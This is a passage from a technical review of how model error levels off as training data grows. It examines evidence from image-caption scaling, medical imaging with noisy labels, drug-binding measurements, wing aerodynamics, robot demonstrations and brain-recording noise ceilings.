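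error = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

where C is the computation used in training and d allows for the fact that even a trivial model gets some answers right. The constant c was necessary because the error of the largest networks stopped following the power law.

The fitted line is not a learning curve, because the network, the training time and the number of images all change together along it. Its floor, c, could therefore come from any of them or from the test. ImageNet's test labels contain errors, but the best network scored 90.8% on a relabelled version, hardly more than its 90.5% on the original. Four leading models scored within half a point of one another on the relabelled test. The best network beat an earlier leader by three points on a newer set of test photographs, so ImageNet probably had little room left to show progress.

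### From one billion to 100 billion pictures

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion web images with their captions, without filtering for quality or language. They trained models to match images with captions, using either all the pairs or random samples of 1 or 10 billion. Each model saw 100 billion pairs, counting repeats, so models trained on the smallest sample went through it 100 times. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

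| Task | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption for a photograph (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Placing household photographs by country or region | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Placing photographs of everyday objects by region | 54.6% | 47.6% | 44.7% |

The last tenfold increase in data made no statistically significant difference on the first two tasks or on established benchmarks in general. It did significantly improve results on tasks that depend on knowing how things look around the world. Performance also improved more for languages that are rare on the web than for common ones.

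All the tasks used the same pictures, noise and networks, so the ImageNet plateau can't be a property of the data alone. Ten billion pictures contain plenty of dogs and bicycles but lack many of the rarer things that the other tasks test. Hutter's toy model, in which a learner errs only on items it has not yet seen, also predicts this difference between tasks.

The largest network had about 600 million parameters. Wang and colleagues argue that its size was not the limit, because a network that is too small should do worse on rare concepts first, and performance on those was improving. This argument is reasonable, but it does not replace testing a larger network. In the 2021 study, going from one to three billion pictures helped only the largest networks, which had up to two billion parameters. It is therefore unclear whether a larger network would change the ImageNet plateau at 100 billion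 pairs.

The group also estimated the ImageNet error that each dataset would allow with unlimited training: 26.7%, 24.5% and 23.3%. The three-point formula puts the floor for these figures at 21.9%. If the middle figure were half a point higher, the formula would give no floor, so a study of this size still can't show where the ImageNet curve levels off.

The effect of quality filtering depended on the test. Keeping the 5 billion pairs with the best-matching captions improved results on the familiar benchmarks, but gave worse results on the culturally diverse tasks than a random English sample of the same size.

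*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar difference between common and rare categories, using a method that chooses which images a model sees during training. As the number of samples seen rose from 0.64 to 2.56 billion, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 67.5% on ImageNet and from 37.3% to 45.5% on a test of rarely pictured categories. The samples came from a collection of 400 million image-text pairs, so the models saw many of them repeatedly, and the gains reflect both longer training and more data. With 2.56 billion samples from another collection, DataComp, ImageNet accuracy was 72.6%. Better images may explain much of that five-point lead, although the two collections also differ in size.

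### When better pretraining stops helping

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, pooled more than 4,800 training runs that researchers had made for other purposes. The networks had 10 million to 10 billion parameters and had pretrained on 300 million web pictures or on a 14-million-picture version of ImageNet. For some 25 other recognition tasks, the group plotted each network's error against its error on the pretraining task and fitted

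task error = k·(pretraining error)^α + floor

As pretraining accuracy rose, accuracy on most of the other tasks levelled off well below 100%, and on some it stopped improving entirely within the range of the data.

The error floor changed when the networks were pretrained on the other collection, and it fell when they got more labelled examples of the new task. An irreducible error would not depend on pretraining, so Abnar and colleagues attribute the floor to the relationship between the two tasks and the amount of task data, which is the mismatch that premise 3 describes. The earliest plateaus were on microscope images of bowel tissue and aerial photographs of land use. On these, features from a middle layer worked at least as well as those from the last layer, so the later layers had apparently learned distinctions that the new task didn't need.

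In controlled runs, adding images, parameters or training time moved a network along the same curve relating pretraining accuracy to accuracy on the target task. A larger network helped only by raising pretraining accuracy, which made almost no difference once the curve was flat. Adding labelled examples of the target task did lower the error floor.

The fitted floors are probably a little too low for practical use, because they assume a pretraining error of zero. A network that learned the true categories could not reach zero error when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

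### Plants with deliberately wrong labels

Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, trained networks from scratch on photographs of seven crops and two weeds. A robot took the photographs against a blue background and labelled them, so almost all the labels were correct. The training sets ranged from 90 to 90,000 images. From about 900 images upwards, error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.62, and the group saw no sign of it levelling off.

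They then changed a random 5% of the training labels to other plants and kept the test labels clean. The exponent fell to about 0.38. Halving the error takes three times as much data with clean training labels and more than six times as much with the noisy ones. Cutting it tenfold takes about 40 times as much clean data or about 440 times as much noisy data.

This conflicts with the simplest version of the view that poor data only increases the amount of data needed. If each noisy label were worth a fixed fraction of a clean one, the noisy curve would be as steep as the clean one. But a floor would also make the noisy curve look shallower. Suppose both curves start at 30% error with 900 images, and at 90,000 images the clean curve reaches 1.7% and the noisy one 5.3%. The noisy result could be a slower decline that continues, or the clean curve plus a floor of 3.5 points. A network that copied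 its training labels would have a floor of about 5%. Beck and colleagues stopped training early, but they used labels with the same noise to decide when to stop. Comparing regularised and unregularised networks at several sizes would distinguish these explanations.

When the training set is small, adding data can help more than enlarging the network. *Mind the (Data) Gap* (2025) tested pretrained models on ecological photographs and found that ten times as many training samples consistently helped more than ten times as much computation.

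### Medical curves that assume their answer

Medical datasets are usually much smaller, and the choice of formula can decide whether researchers find a ceiling. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *How Much Data Is Needed*, trained a network to tell which of six body regions a CT slice shows. With 5 images per region it was right 8% of the time, and with 200 it was right 95.7% of the time. (They counted an answer only if the network was more than 95% sure of it.) They fitted

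accuracy = 100 + b₁·n^(b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are negative, so accuracy always approaches 100%. The curve predicted 98% accuracy with 1,000 images per region, and the real figure was 97.25%. It also predicted that 99.5% would take 4,092 images per region.

At 1,000 images, the measured error was 2.75%, not the forecast 2%. It had fallen only from 4.3% at 200 images. At that pace, 99.5% accuracy would take about 420,000 images per region, a hundred times the forecast. Two points can't support a firm forecast, though, and an accuracy ceiling a little above 97.25% would fit them as well. For this task, an accuracy limit of 100% is at least plausible, because Cho and colleagues left out the slices between regions, where the right label is debatable.

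*Effect of Dataset Size and Medical Image Modality*, a study of networks that outline kidney tumours, has the opposite problem. It covers 350 CT and 350 MR images and fits

score = highest − (highest − lowest)·e^(−k·n)

The fitted curve always levels off quickly. The study places the plateau where the score comes within 0.01 of the fitted maximum, so the method would report a plateau even if the true curve were a slow power law.

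Other medical papers locate the plateau by eye. *Deep learning to detect macular atrophy in wet age-related macular degeneration* puts it at 80% of 1,784 training images, and *Automated measurement of Little's Irregularity Index on intraoral photographs* puts it at about 90 of 225 photographs of teeth. Both papers conclude that they had enough data. In the first, the full training set is only 1.25 times the size at the supposed plateau. If error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3, that much extra data would reduce the error by only 6.5%, which is easy to miss. Both curves are too short to rule out that bigger networks, better outlines or ten times as many images would have moved the plateau.

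### When the doctors disagree

For many diagnoses, the label is one doctor's reading of an image, and another doctor might read it differently. A well-studied example is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, which doctors grade in five steps from photographs of the retina. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, cite earlier studies in which agreement between graders ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

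Such disagreement limits both what a model can learn and what a test can measure. Suppose 10% of images show disease, and a reader misses a fifth of these and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. Tested against this reader's labels, a perfect model would seem to find only 90% of cases, and a fifth of its positive results would count as false. In training, the missed cases lower the probabilities that a network learns, so the right threshold for calling an image diseased falls from 0.5 to about 0.4.

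Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 test images separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, a single specialist found between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and a majority vote of the three found 88%. If three readers each missed 22% of cases independently, their majority would miss about 12%, almost exactly the observed rate. The specialists' errors therefore look mostly independent, and a large set of single readings can average out such errors. The consensus still misses any case that all three specialists missed.

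Some errors were systematic. Where the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists differed from the consensus, 36% of the errors were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20% came from artefacts. Dust or a flaw in a lens can repeatedly look like a lesion in pictures from the same camera.

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues, an overlapping team at Google, reported that a retinopathy model stopped improving at about 60,000 images. The 2017 model trained on 1.6 million images, most of them graded during ordinary screening. The team also used sharper pictures and a newer network, and chose the model's settings using 3,737 images with consensus grades. For moderate or worse disease, the chance that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one rose from 0.942 to 0.986. This shows that the task allowed better performance than the earlier plateau, but the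 team changed too many things at once for us to tell how much each contributed. The images with consensus grades weren't used for training, so the result doesn't show that better training labels raise a ceiling.

It does show that better test labels can reveal progress. For mild or worse disease, higher image resolution raised the ranking score by less than 0.01 when the test used majority votes, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when it used the consensus. Anyone who had only the majority votes would have concluded that resolution hardly mattered. Above about 450 pixels across, higher resolution added little on either measure.

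A biopsy can settle cases that readers cannot, because the label comes from tissue rather than the image. But doctors mainly biopsy patients who already look suspicious, so biopsied patients differ from patients in general. The retinopathy and chest X-ray studies below had no biopsy labels, so it is unknown how such labels would change their learning curves. For swelling at the centre of the retina, Krause and colleagues recommend cross-sectional scans, because their photographs showed the swelling only indirectly.

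### Chest X-rays

Radiology Business' *When training AI to classify chest x-rays, is more data always better?* describes a Stanford study by Jared Dunnmon and colleagues. Their networks accurately separated normal from abnormal X-rays after training on 20,000 images, and 180,000 more brought only "marginal" benefits. The training labels came from the radiologist on duty, while experts labelled the 533 test images by hand. If accuracy is near 90%, a test of that size has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it could miss a small but real gain. Separating normal from abnormal X-rays is also a coarse task, and detecting rarer findings may need far more images.

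In the largest recent test, *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), Ilse, Sharma and colleagues continued pretraining two existing models on 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. MedImageInsight learns by matching X-rays with radiologists' reports, while RAD-DINO learns from images alone. They then trained a small classifier on top of each model to detect 20 categories, always using the same labelled set. The score is average precision, which rewards finding true cases without false alarms. Random guessing scores about the share of X-rays that show the finding.

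| Finding | Share of X-rays | MedImageInsight as released | After 3.5 million Mayo X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 2.6% | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Thickened airway walls | 0.6% | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Average of all 20 | | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The average was still rising, but very slowly, with an exponent of 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. At the faster rate, ten times as many X-rays add about 1.5 points, and reaching an average of 60 would take on the order of 100 billion X-rays. Every run made the same number of passes over its data, so runs on the largest set involved over 100 times as much training as runs on the smallest, and some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from more data.

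Ilse and colleagues blame the lowest scores on disagreement among radiologists, mistakes in the reports and errors by the language model that turned the reports into labels. This is plausible but untested, because the group didn't have a panel relabel the test images. The low-scoring findings are also rare, which lowers average precision even when the labels are perfect. The small classifier was trained and tested on labels from the same process, so any mistakes common to both sets of labels would not show up in the score.

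Adding labels helped with the tubes and lines that doctors place in patients, which reports often describe only briefly. When the group gave MedImageInsight a list of the tubes in each X-ray as well as the report, its score for detecting misplaced ones rose from 33.2 to 37.2. RAD-DINO, which uses no text, scored 41.3, so changing the training method helped more than adding labels. On these tube tasks, the report-trained model levelled off sooner than the image-only one. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), which used two billion web pictures, found a similar difference. Detection of misplaced tubes soon levelled off for all the models, perhaps because only about 12% of the X-rays showed one.

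Training on only 30,000 additional Mayo images was enough for MedImageInsight to beat its released version on Mayo's own X-rays. But on a public set of 9,000 X-rays from elsewhere, RAD-DINO got worse as it trained on more Mayo images, with its score falling from 60.2 as released to 57.7 after all 3.5 million. Ilse and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two sources and to the model forgetting what it had learned before.

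## Evidence from chemistry, engineering, robotics and brain recordings

Ilse and colleagues suspected that faulty labels were limiting their X-ray scores, but they had no panel of experts to relabel the test images. Researchers in some other fields can check their labels without training a model, by rerunning a calculation or repeating a measurement. This makes it easier to identify the cause of an error floor, although not every study below ran such checks.

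### Energies that a program calculates

Chemists train models to predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. The labels usually come from a quantum-mechanical calculation that always gives the same energy for the same positions, so *Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency* puts the error floor at zero for exact labels.

The model's error can fall toward zero only when it is tested against answers from the program that generated its training data. Most such programs only approximate the true values, and the model learns their mistakes too. Against laboratory measurements, its error would level off near the program's error.

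The study's mirror-image labels create a floor even in a test against the program. The researchers tried them on a single water molecule, whose energy is almost the same when its atoms move equally far from their resting positions in opposite directions. With unlimited data, every arrangement ends up with two labels, its own energy and the energy of its mirror image. A model trained on squared error settles on their average, so

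remaining error = ½ × |energy − energy of the mirror image|

The researchers also tried a corrected label. They calculated the energy the molecule would have if its bonds were ideal springs. If the real energy was slightly above that value, they assumed the mirror image's energy was below it by the same amount. The table gives the floors for the molecule's three vibrations, in thousandths of an electronvolt.

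| Vibration | Floor with copied labels | Floor with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bending | 0.785 | 0.021 |
| Both bonds stretching together | 1.324 | 0.056 |
| One bond stretching as the other shrinks | Below 0.001 | 0.054 |

In the last row, the mirror image only swaps the two hydrogen atoms, so the copied label is exactly right and the correction introduces an error.

With all three vibrations, the corrected labels improved on ordinary training by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9, close to the doubling that a perfect mirror would give. After about 40 calculations, however, the model trained without mirror images was more accurate. The error floor of 0.20 was only about a two-hundredth of the error that chemists usually aim to stay within. But it mattered when the researchers used the same models to predict the infrared light that water absorbs, which depends on the finer shape of the energy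 curve. After 128 calculations, the ordinary model put one absorption peak at 3,733 units, against a reference value of 3,724. The model with corrected labels put it at 3,503, farther from the reference than the 3,894 that ideal springs give.

These models were kernel regressions with three inputs, not deep networks, but the averaging argument should still apply to any model flexible enough to fit the average.

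### Laboratory measurements that disagree

Drug researchers usually use a logarithmic scale to express how tightly a compound binds to a protein. One log unit is a tenfold difference in concentration, and 0.3 is a twofold difference. Many machine-learning datasets come from ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements. In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) looked for compounds that had been tested against the same protein in different assays (laboratory tests). An IC50 is the concentration that halves a biological response, and it depends on the test conditions. A Ki describes the binding itself and in principle should not depend on them.

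| Measurements compared | Differ more than twofold | Differ more than tenfold | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC50, light checks | 64% | 27% | 38,022 |
| IC50, recorded conditions must match | 48% | 13% | 340 |
| Ki, light checks | 67% | 30% | 7,734 |
| Ki, recorded conditions must match | 69% | 32% | 2,434 |
| Ki, suspect assays also removed | 58% | 25% | 115 |

Strict matching improved the IC50 data but discarded almost 99% of the compounds. It did not improve the Ki data, partly because of 32 assays of one human protein whose papers shared a corresponding author and sometimes gave inconsistent results. Landrum and Riniker found this problem only by rereading the papers. They then removed 239 assays that overlapped with one of the suspect assays.

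Repeating an assay in the same laboratory would miss most of the disagreement between assays. In *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations*, Ross, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared two assays' measurements of the differences in binding strength between the same compounds. The assays typically disagreed by 0.91 kcal/mol, or about 0.66 log units. From the spread of repeats within single assays, the researchers estimated that repeat error alone would cause a disagreement of 0.33 kcal/mol. Because independent errors add as squares, repeat error explains only about an eighth of the variance, and the rest comes from differences between the experiments. In one published case, for example, a glass container absorbed a compound that a plastic one did not.

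Some of these differences come from inputs the model isn't given. *Assay-Aware BindingDB* (2026) gave a model the experimental conditions along with the protein and the compound. The improvement in predictions was statistically significant when the model trained on four assay types together, and for three of the four types when it trained on each separately. For a model that sees only the compound and the protein, unrecorded conditions set a minimum error that more data of the same kind cannot reduce.

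### How measurement error caps the score

Even a model that knew every true binding strength would disagree with an imperfect measurement. *Best practices for constructing, preparing, and evaluating protein-ligand binding affinity benchmarks* (2021) relates the highest achievable R², the share of variation that predictions explain, to the measurement error and the spread of the data:

highest R² = 1 − (measurement error / spread of measured values)²

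where both quantities are standard deviations. The number of compounds does not appear in the formula.

| Spread of the data | Highest R² with an error of 0.3 log units | Highest R² with an error of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 log unit | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 log units | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 2 log units | 0.98 | 0.88 |

An error of 0.3 is a common estimate for a single laboratory, and 0.69 is a common one for public data from many.

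Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, estimated such caps for nine datasets by adding realistic noise to the labels and scoring the noisy labels against the originals. Enlarging a dataset made the estimate more certain but did not raise the cap. The table shows five of the nine.

| Dataset | Compounds | Measure | Cap | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
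| Binding to many proteins | 285 | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Binding to one protein | 1,513 | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| Solubility in water | 9,982 | Average error (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Passage through gut cells | 906 | Average error (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Passage through an artificial membrane | 4,367 | R² (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.81 |

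The first three models have room to improve, so measurement error isn't what limits them. The last two exceed their caps, and Crusius and colleagues warn that these models may have fitted noise. But a model can't predict a purely random error in a measurement it has never seen, so either the estimated error is too large or the test measurements share errors with the training ones. Shared errors are plausible for the membrane data, where one assay produced every measurement and a random split may have put near-identical compounds in both the training and test sets.

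The cap applies to the measured score, not to the model, which can average over random errors in its training labels. *Improved Machine Learning Predictions of EC50s Using Uncertainty Estimation from Dose–Response Data* cites Kolmar and Grulke, who added artificial noise to their datasets, found that models could be more accurate than their training data, and warned that noisy test labels can make accuracy estimates misleading. Measuring each test compound several times would raise the cap and might reveal progress that a single measurement hides.

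Physical simulation is an alternative to learned models here. In Ross and colleagues' benchmark, a leading simulation program had a typical error of 1.25 kcal/mol and an R² of 0.56, while assays typically differed from each other by 0.91 kcal/mol, with an R² of 0.79. Ross and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the program, describe it as comparable to experiment when users prepare its inputs carefully, but there is a clear gap in their own figures.

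*Balancing Data Quantity and Quality* (Schiebroek, Landrum and Riniker, 2026) tested whether it is better to pool all the assays for a protein or only those with matching conditions. Pooling all of them roughly doubled the data and raised the average disagreement between duplicate measurements from 0.51 to 0.55 log units. Neither choice was meaningfully better across 422 test assays. This is a weak test of whether data quality sets a floor on error, because the two training sets differed so little in noise. Changing the random starting point of a neural network moved its typical error by 0.3 to 0.4 log units, far more than the difference in noise.

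All the models ranked the test compounds poorly, and measurement error explains little of this. Each test set came from one assay and typically covered 2.5 log units. If the values were evenly spread, an error of 0.3 log units would still allow an R² of about 0.83. A more likely cause is that compounds from different assays were barely more alike than random ones, so the training data contained little that resembled the test compounds.

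### Wings in gusts and in simulations

Olivucci and Rival (2026), in *The search for the gust-wing interaction textbook*, built a wall of 81 computer-controlled fans to blow random gusts at a small triangular wing. From 100 one-minute runs they extracted 1,031 gust events. They trained a 977-parameter network to predict the wing's lift from four pressure readings taken at the same moment. Training sets ranged from 2 to 700 events, and the network's error on new events stopped falling at about 500.

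Olivucci and Rival interpret the plateau as the noise level, but they did not measure the noise separately. The plateau could also occur because the network is too small, although they chose its size by a search, or because its inputs are incomplete. Lift in a changing wind depends partly on what the air was doing a moment earlier, and the network receives no data about that.

Too little variety probably didn't cause the plateau, at least for the gusts this machine can make. Olivucci and Rival used a clustering method to pick the most representative events. Ten of these brought the error within 20% of the plateau, and 50 brought it within 1%, so the other several hundred events were mostly repeats. A larger network and a few earlier pressure readings would be easy to try. If neither lowered the error, noise would be the best remaining explanation.

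Simulated wings have no measurement noise. In *OptiWing3D*, Diniz and Fuge (2025) used an optimiser to reshape 776 wings to reduce drag in simulated air, then trained a generator to propose the finished shape and its angle to the wind. They concluded that about 350 training wings capture most of what the model can learn, based on how much each extra wing reduced the error, as a percentage of the error with 50 wings. For the angle, this reduction fell from about 0.7% per wing between 50 and 100 wings to under 0.1% beyond 250 and under 0.05% past 450.

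Those figures can be explained without a floor. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.62 gives 0.7%, 0.09% and 0.035% at the same points, and going from 350 wings to 700 would still cut its error by 35%. In some runs past 450 wings the angle got worse, but with two models per size and 77 test wings, that could be chance. If there is a real plateau, the likely cause is the model, which Diniz and Fuge point out works with a compressed description of each wing that loses some detail.

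*Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of the Dielectric Constant and Bandgap of Polymers* makes a similar diagnosis from even less data. For one electrical property of 284 polymers, the study reports an R² of 0.36 with 56 molecules, 0.55 with 142, 0.60 with 227 and 0.61 with all of them. It attributes the limited accuracy to the way the model represents molecules and rules out the quantity of data as the cause. But the unexplained share of the variance fell from 45% to 39% between 142 and 284 molecules, a relative reduction of 13%, so the curve had not flattened. The gains seem to be shrinking, but a fivefold range of dataset sizes can't show where the curve would level off.

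### Robot demonstrations

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying recorded demonstrations. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) had people use hand-held grippers to record over 40,000 demonstrations in many real places, mostly of pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times, always in places or with objects absent from the training data. They used a large pretrained vision network so that network size would not limit performance.

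The robots scored above 0.8 out of 1 on new objects after training on demonstrations of 8 objects in one place, and above 0.9 after training on 32. New places were harder to master than new objects. The first extra demonstrations per place or object helped, but later ones hardly did. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this work, gives the figures for training places that each had its own object.

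| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations at which performance levelled off | Per place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 50 |
| 16 | 800 | 50 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 50 |

A simple averaging model accounts for this pattern. Suppose a robot learns from M places with K demonstrations in each. Let B measure how much places differ from one another, and W how much demonstrations differ within one place. Then

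error ≈ B/M + W/(M·K)

More demonstrations shrink only the second term, so the error levels off at B/M. The value of K at which the second term becomes negligible depends on W and B but not on M, which matches the constant 50 in the table. Under the formula, spreading a fixed total number of demonstrations over more places lowers the error, which Lin and colleagues also observed.

This plateau appears if "more data of the same kind" means more recordings from the same 8 kitchens. Recordings from new kitchens keep lowering the error, even though their demonstrations are no better than those from the first eight, so the quality of individual examples does not explain the plateau.

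Based on this, Lin and colleagues proposed collecting 50 demonstrations with one object in each of 32 places. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in 8 new places. It is unknown whether data from hundreds of places would eliminate the remaining failures. A 90% success rate over 40 trials has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so small gains would be hard to detect.

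Later work supports the emphasis on variety. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the number of different tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations per task, and that varied scenes help more than varied skills. HubEgo-100K also describes a 2025 experiment by Black and colleagues that spread a fixed number of samples over 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the robot trained on data from all 104 performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

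*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 robot policies on two tasks, with a box drawn around the object to handle, and compared four formulas for the learning curve. Scores rose with the number of different objects, but by less each time, and the paper argues for a curve that saturates over a power law that grows without bound. Scores can't exceed 100%, so some flattening is inevitable and doesn't imply a limit below perfect performance.

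Variety may also be getting easier to produce. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent turn photographs or video of a real scene into a simulated copy, then generate many variants with different objects, layouts and lighting. More simulated practice improved the robots' performance, and more variants improved it on unfamiliar scenes even when the amount of practice stayed the same. The skills carried over to real robots. The agent tries to reduce the mismatch between simulation and reality by comparing simulated motion with recordings of real motion, but the mismatch could still set an error floor, as it did for synthetic radio signals.

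### Repeated recordings of the same brain

Neuroscientists train models to predict how a brain area responds to a picture or a sentence. The same picture produces a different response each time, so researchers show the test pictures repeatedly and average the responses. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of the average response would get. If r is the correlation between two single showings and n is the number of showings averaged, then

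highest share of variance explained = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Suppose the noise has twice the variance of the real response, which makes r one-third.

| Showings averaged | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 40 | 95% |

When the noise ceiling is 60%, a model that explains 42% of the variance in brain responses averaged over three showings of a stimulus has reached 70% of the ceiling. Researchers usually report the 70% figure, because the 42% figure reflects both the model's errors and the scanner's measurement noise.

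In the 2023 Algonauts competition, teams predicted brain-scan responses to photographs from eight volunteers, who each saw up to 10,000 pictures up to three times. The winning entry, by Huzheng Yang and colleagues, scored about 71 on a scale where 100 is the noise ceiling. Without information about which pictures the volunteer had seen before, it scored about 61. Part of what looked like noise was therefore the volunteer's memory, much as unrecorded assay conditions look like noise in binding data. A ceiling that treats every difference between showings as noise limits only models whose sole input is the current picture.

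Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found in 2023 that predictions of brain responses to stories improved with the logarithm of both the language model's size and the amount of recorded data. The best models were near the ceiling in a few areas, including higher auditory cortex, but could still improve elsewhere.

The same approach works for other repeatable experiments. *VEFill* predicts how mutations affect proteins and compares its correlation with measured results against a ceiling based on simulated repeats. Across 139 protein domains, the ceilings ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 and the model's correlations from 0.52 to 0.91. Most correlations were a little below their ceilings. A few were slightly above because both numbers are estimates from limited samples.

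### Sorting the floors by cause

| Case | Where the curve flattened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Water energies with mirror labels | Tens of calculations | Slightly wrong labels |
| Drug binding | No common size | Measurement error for the score, and unfamiliar compounds for the model |
| Lift in gusts | About 500 events | Unresolved between noise, missing history and a small network |
| Simulated wings | 350 reported, but not established | The model, if the plateau is real |
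| Robot demonstrations | About 50 per place | Too few different places |
| Brain responses | Still rising in many areas | Noise, and changes in the volunteer's state |

Measurement noise limits a model's score mostly through the test data. Repeating the test measurements would raise the score of an unchanged model, but more training data would not raise it past the limit. In robotics, the limit comes from what the robot has learned, so more careful testing would not change it.
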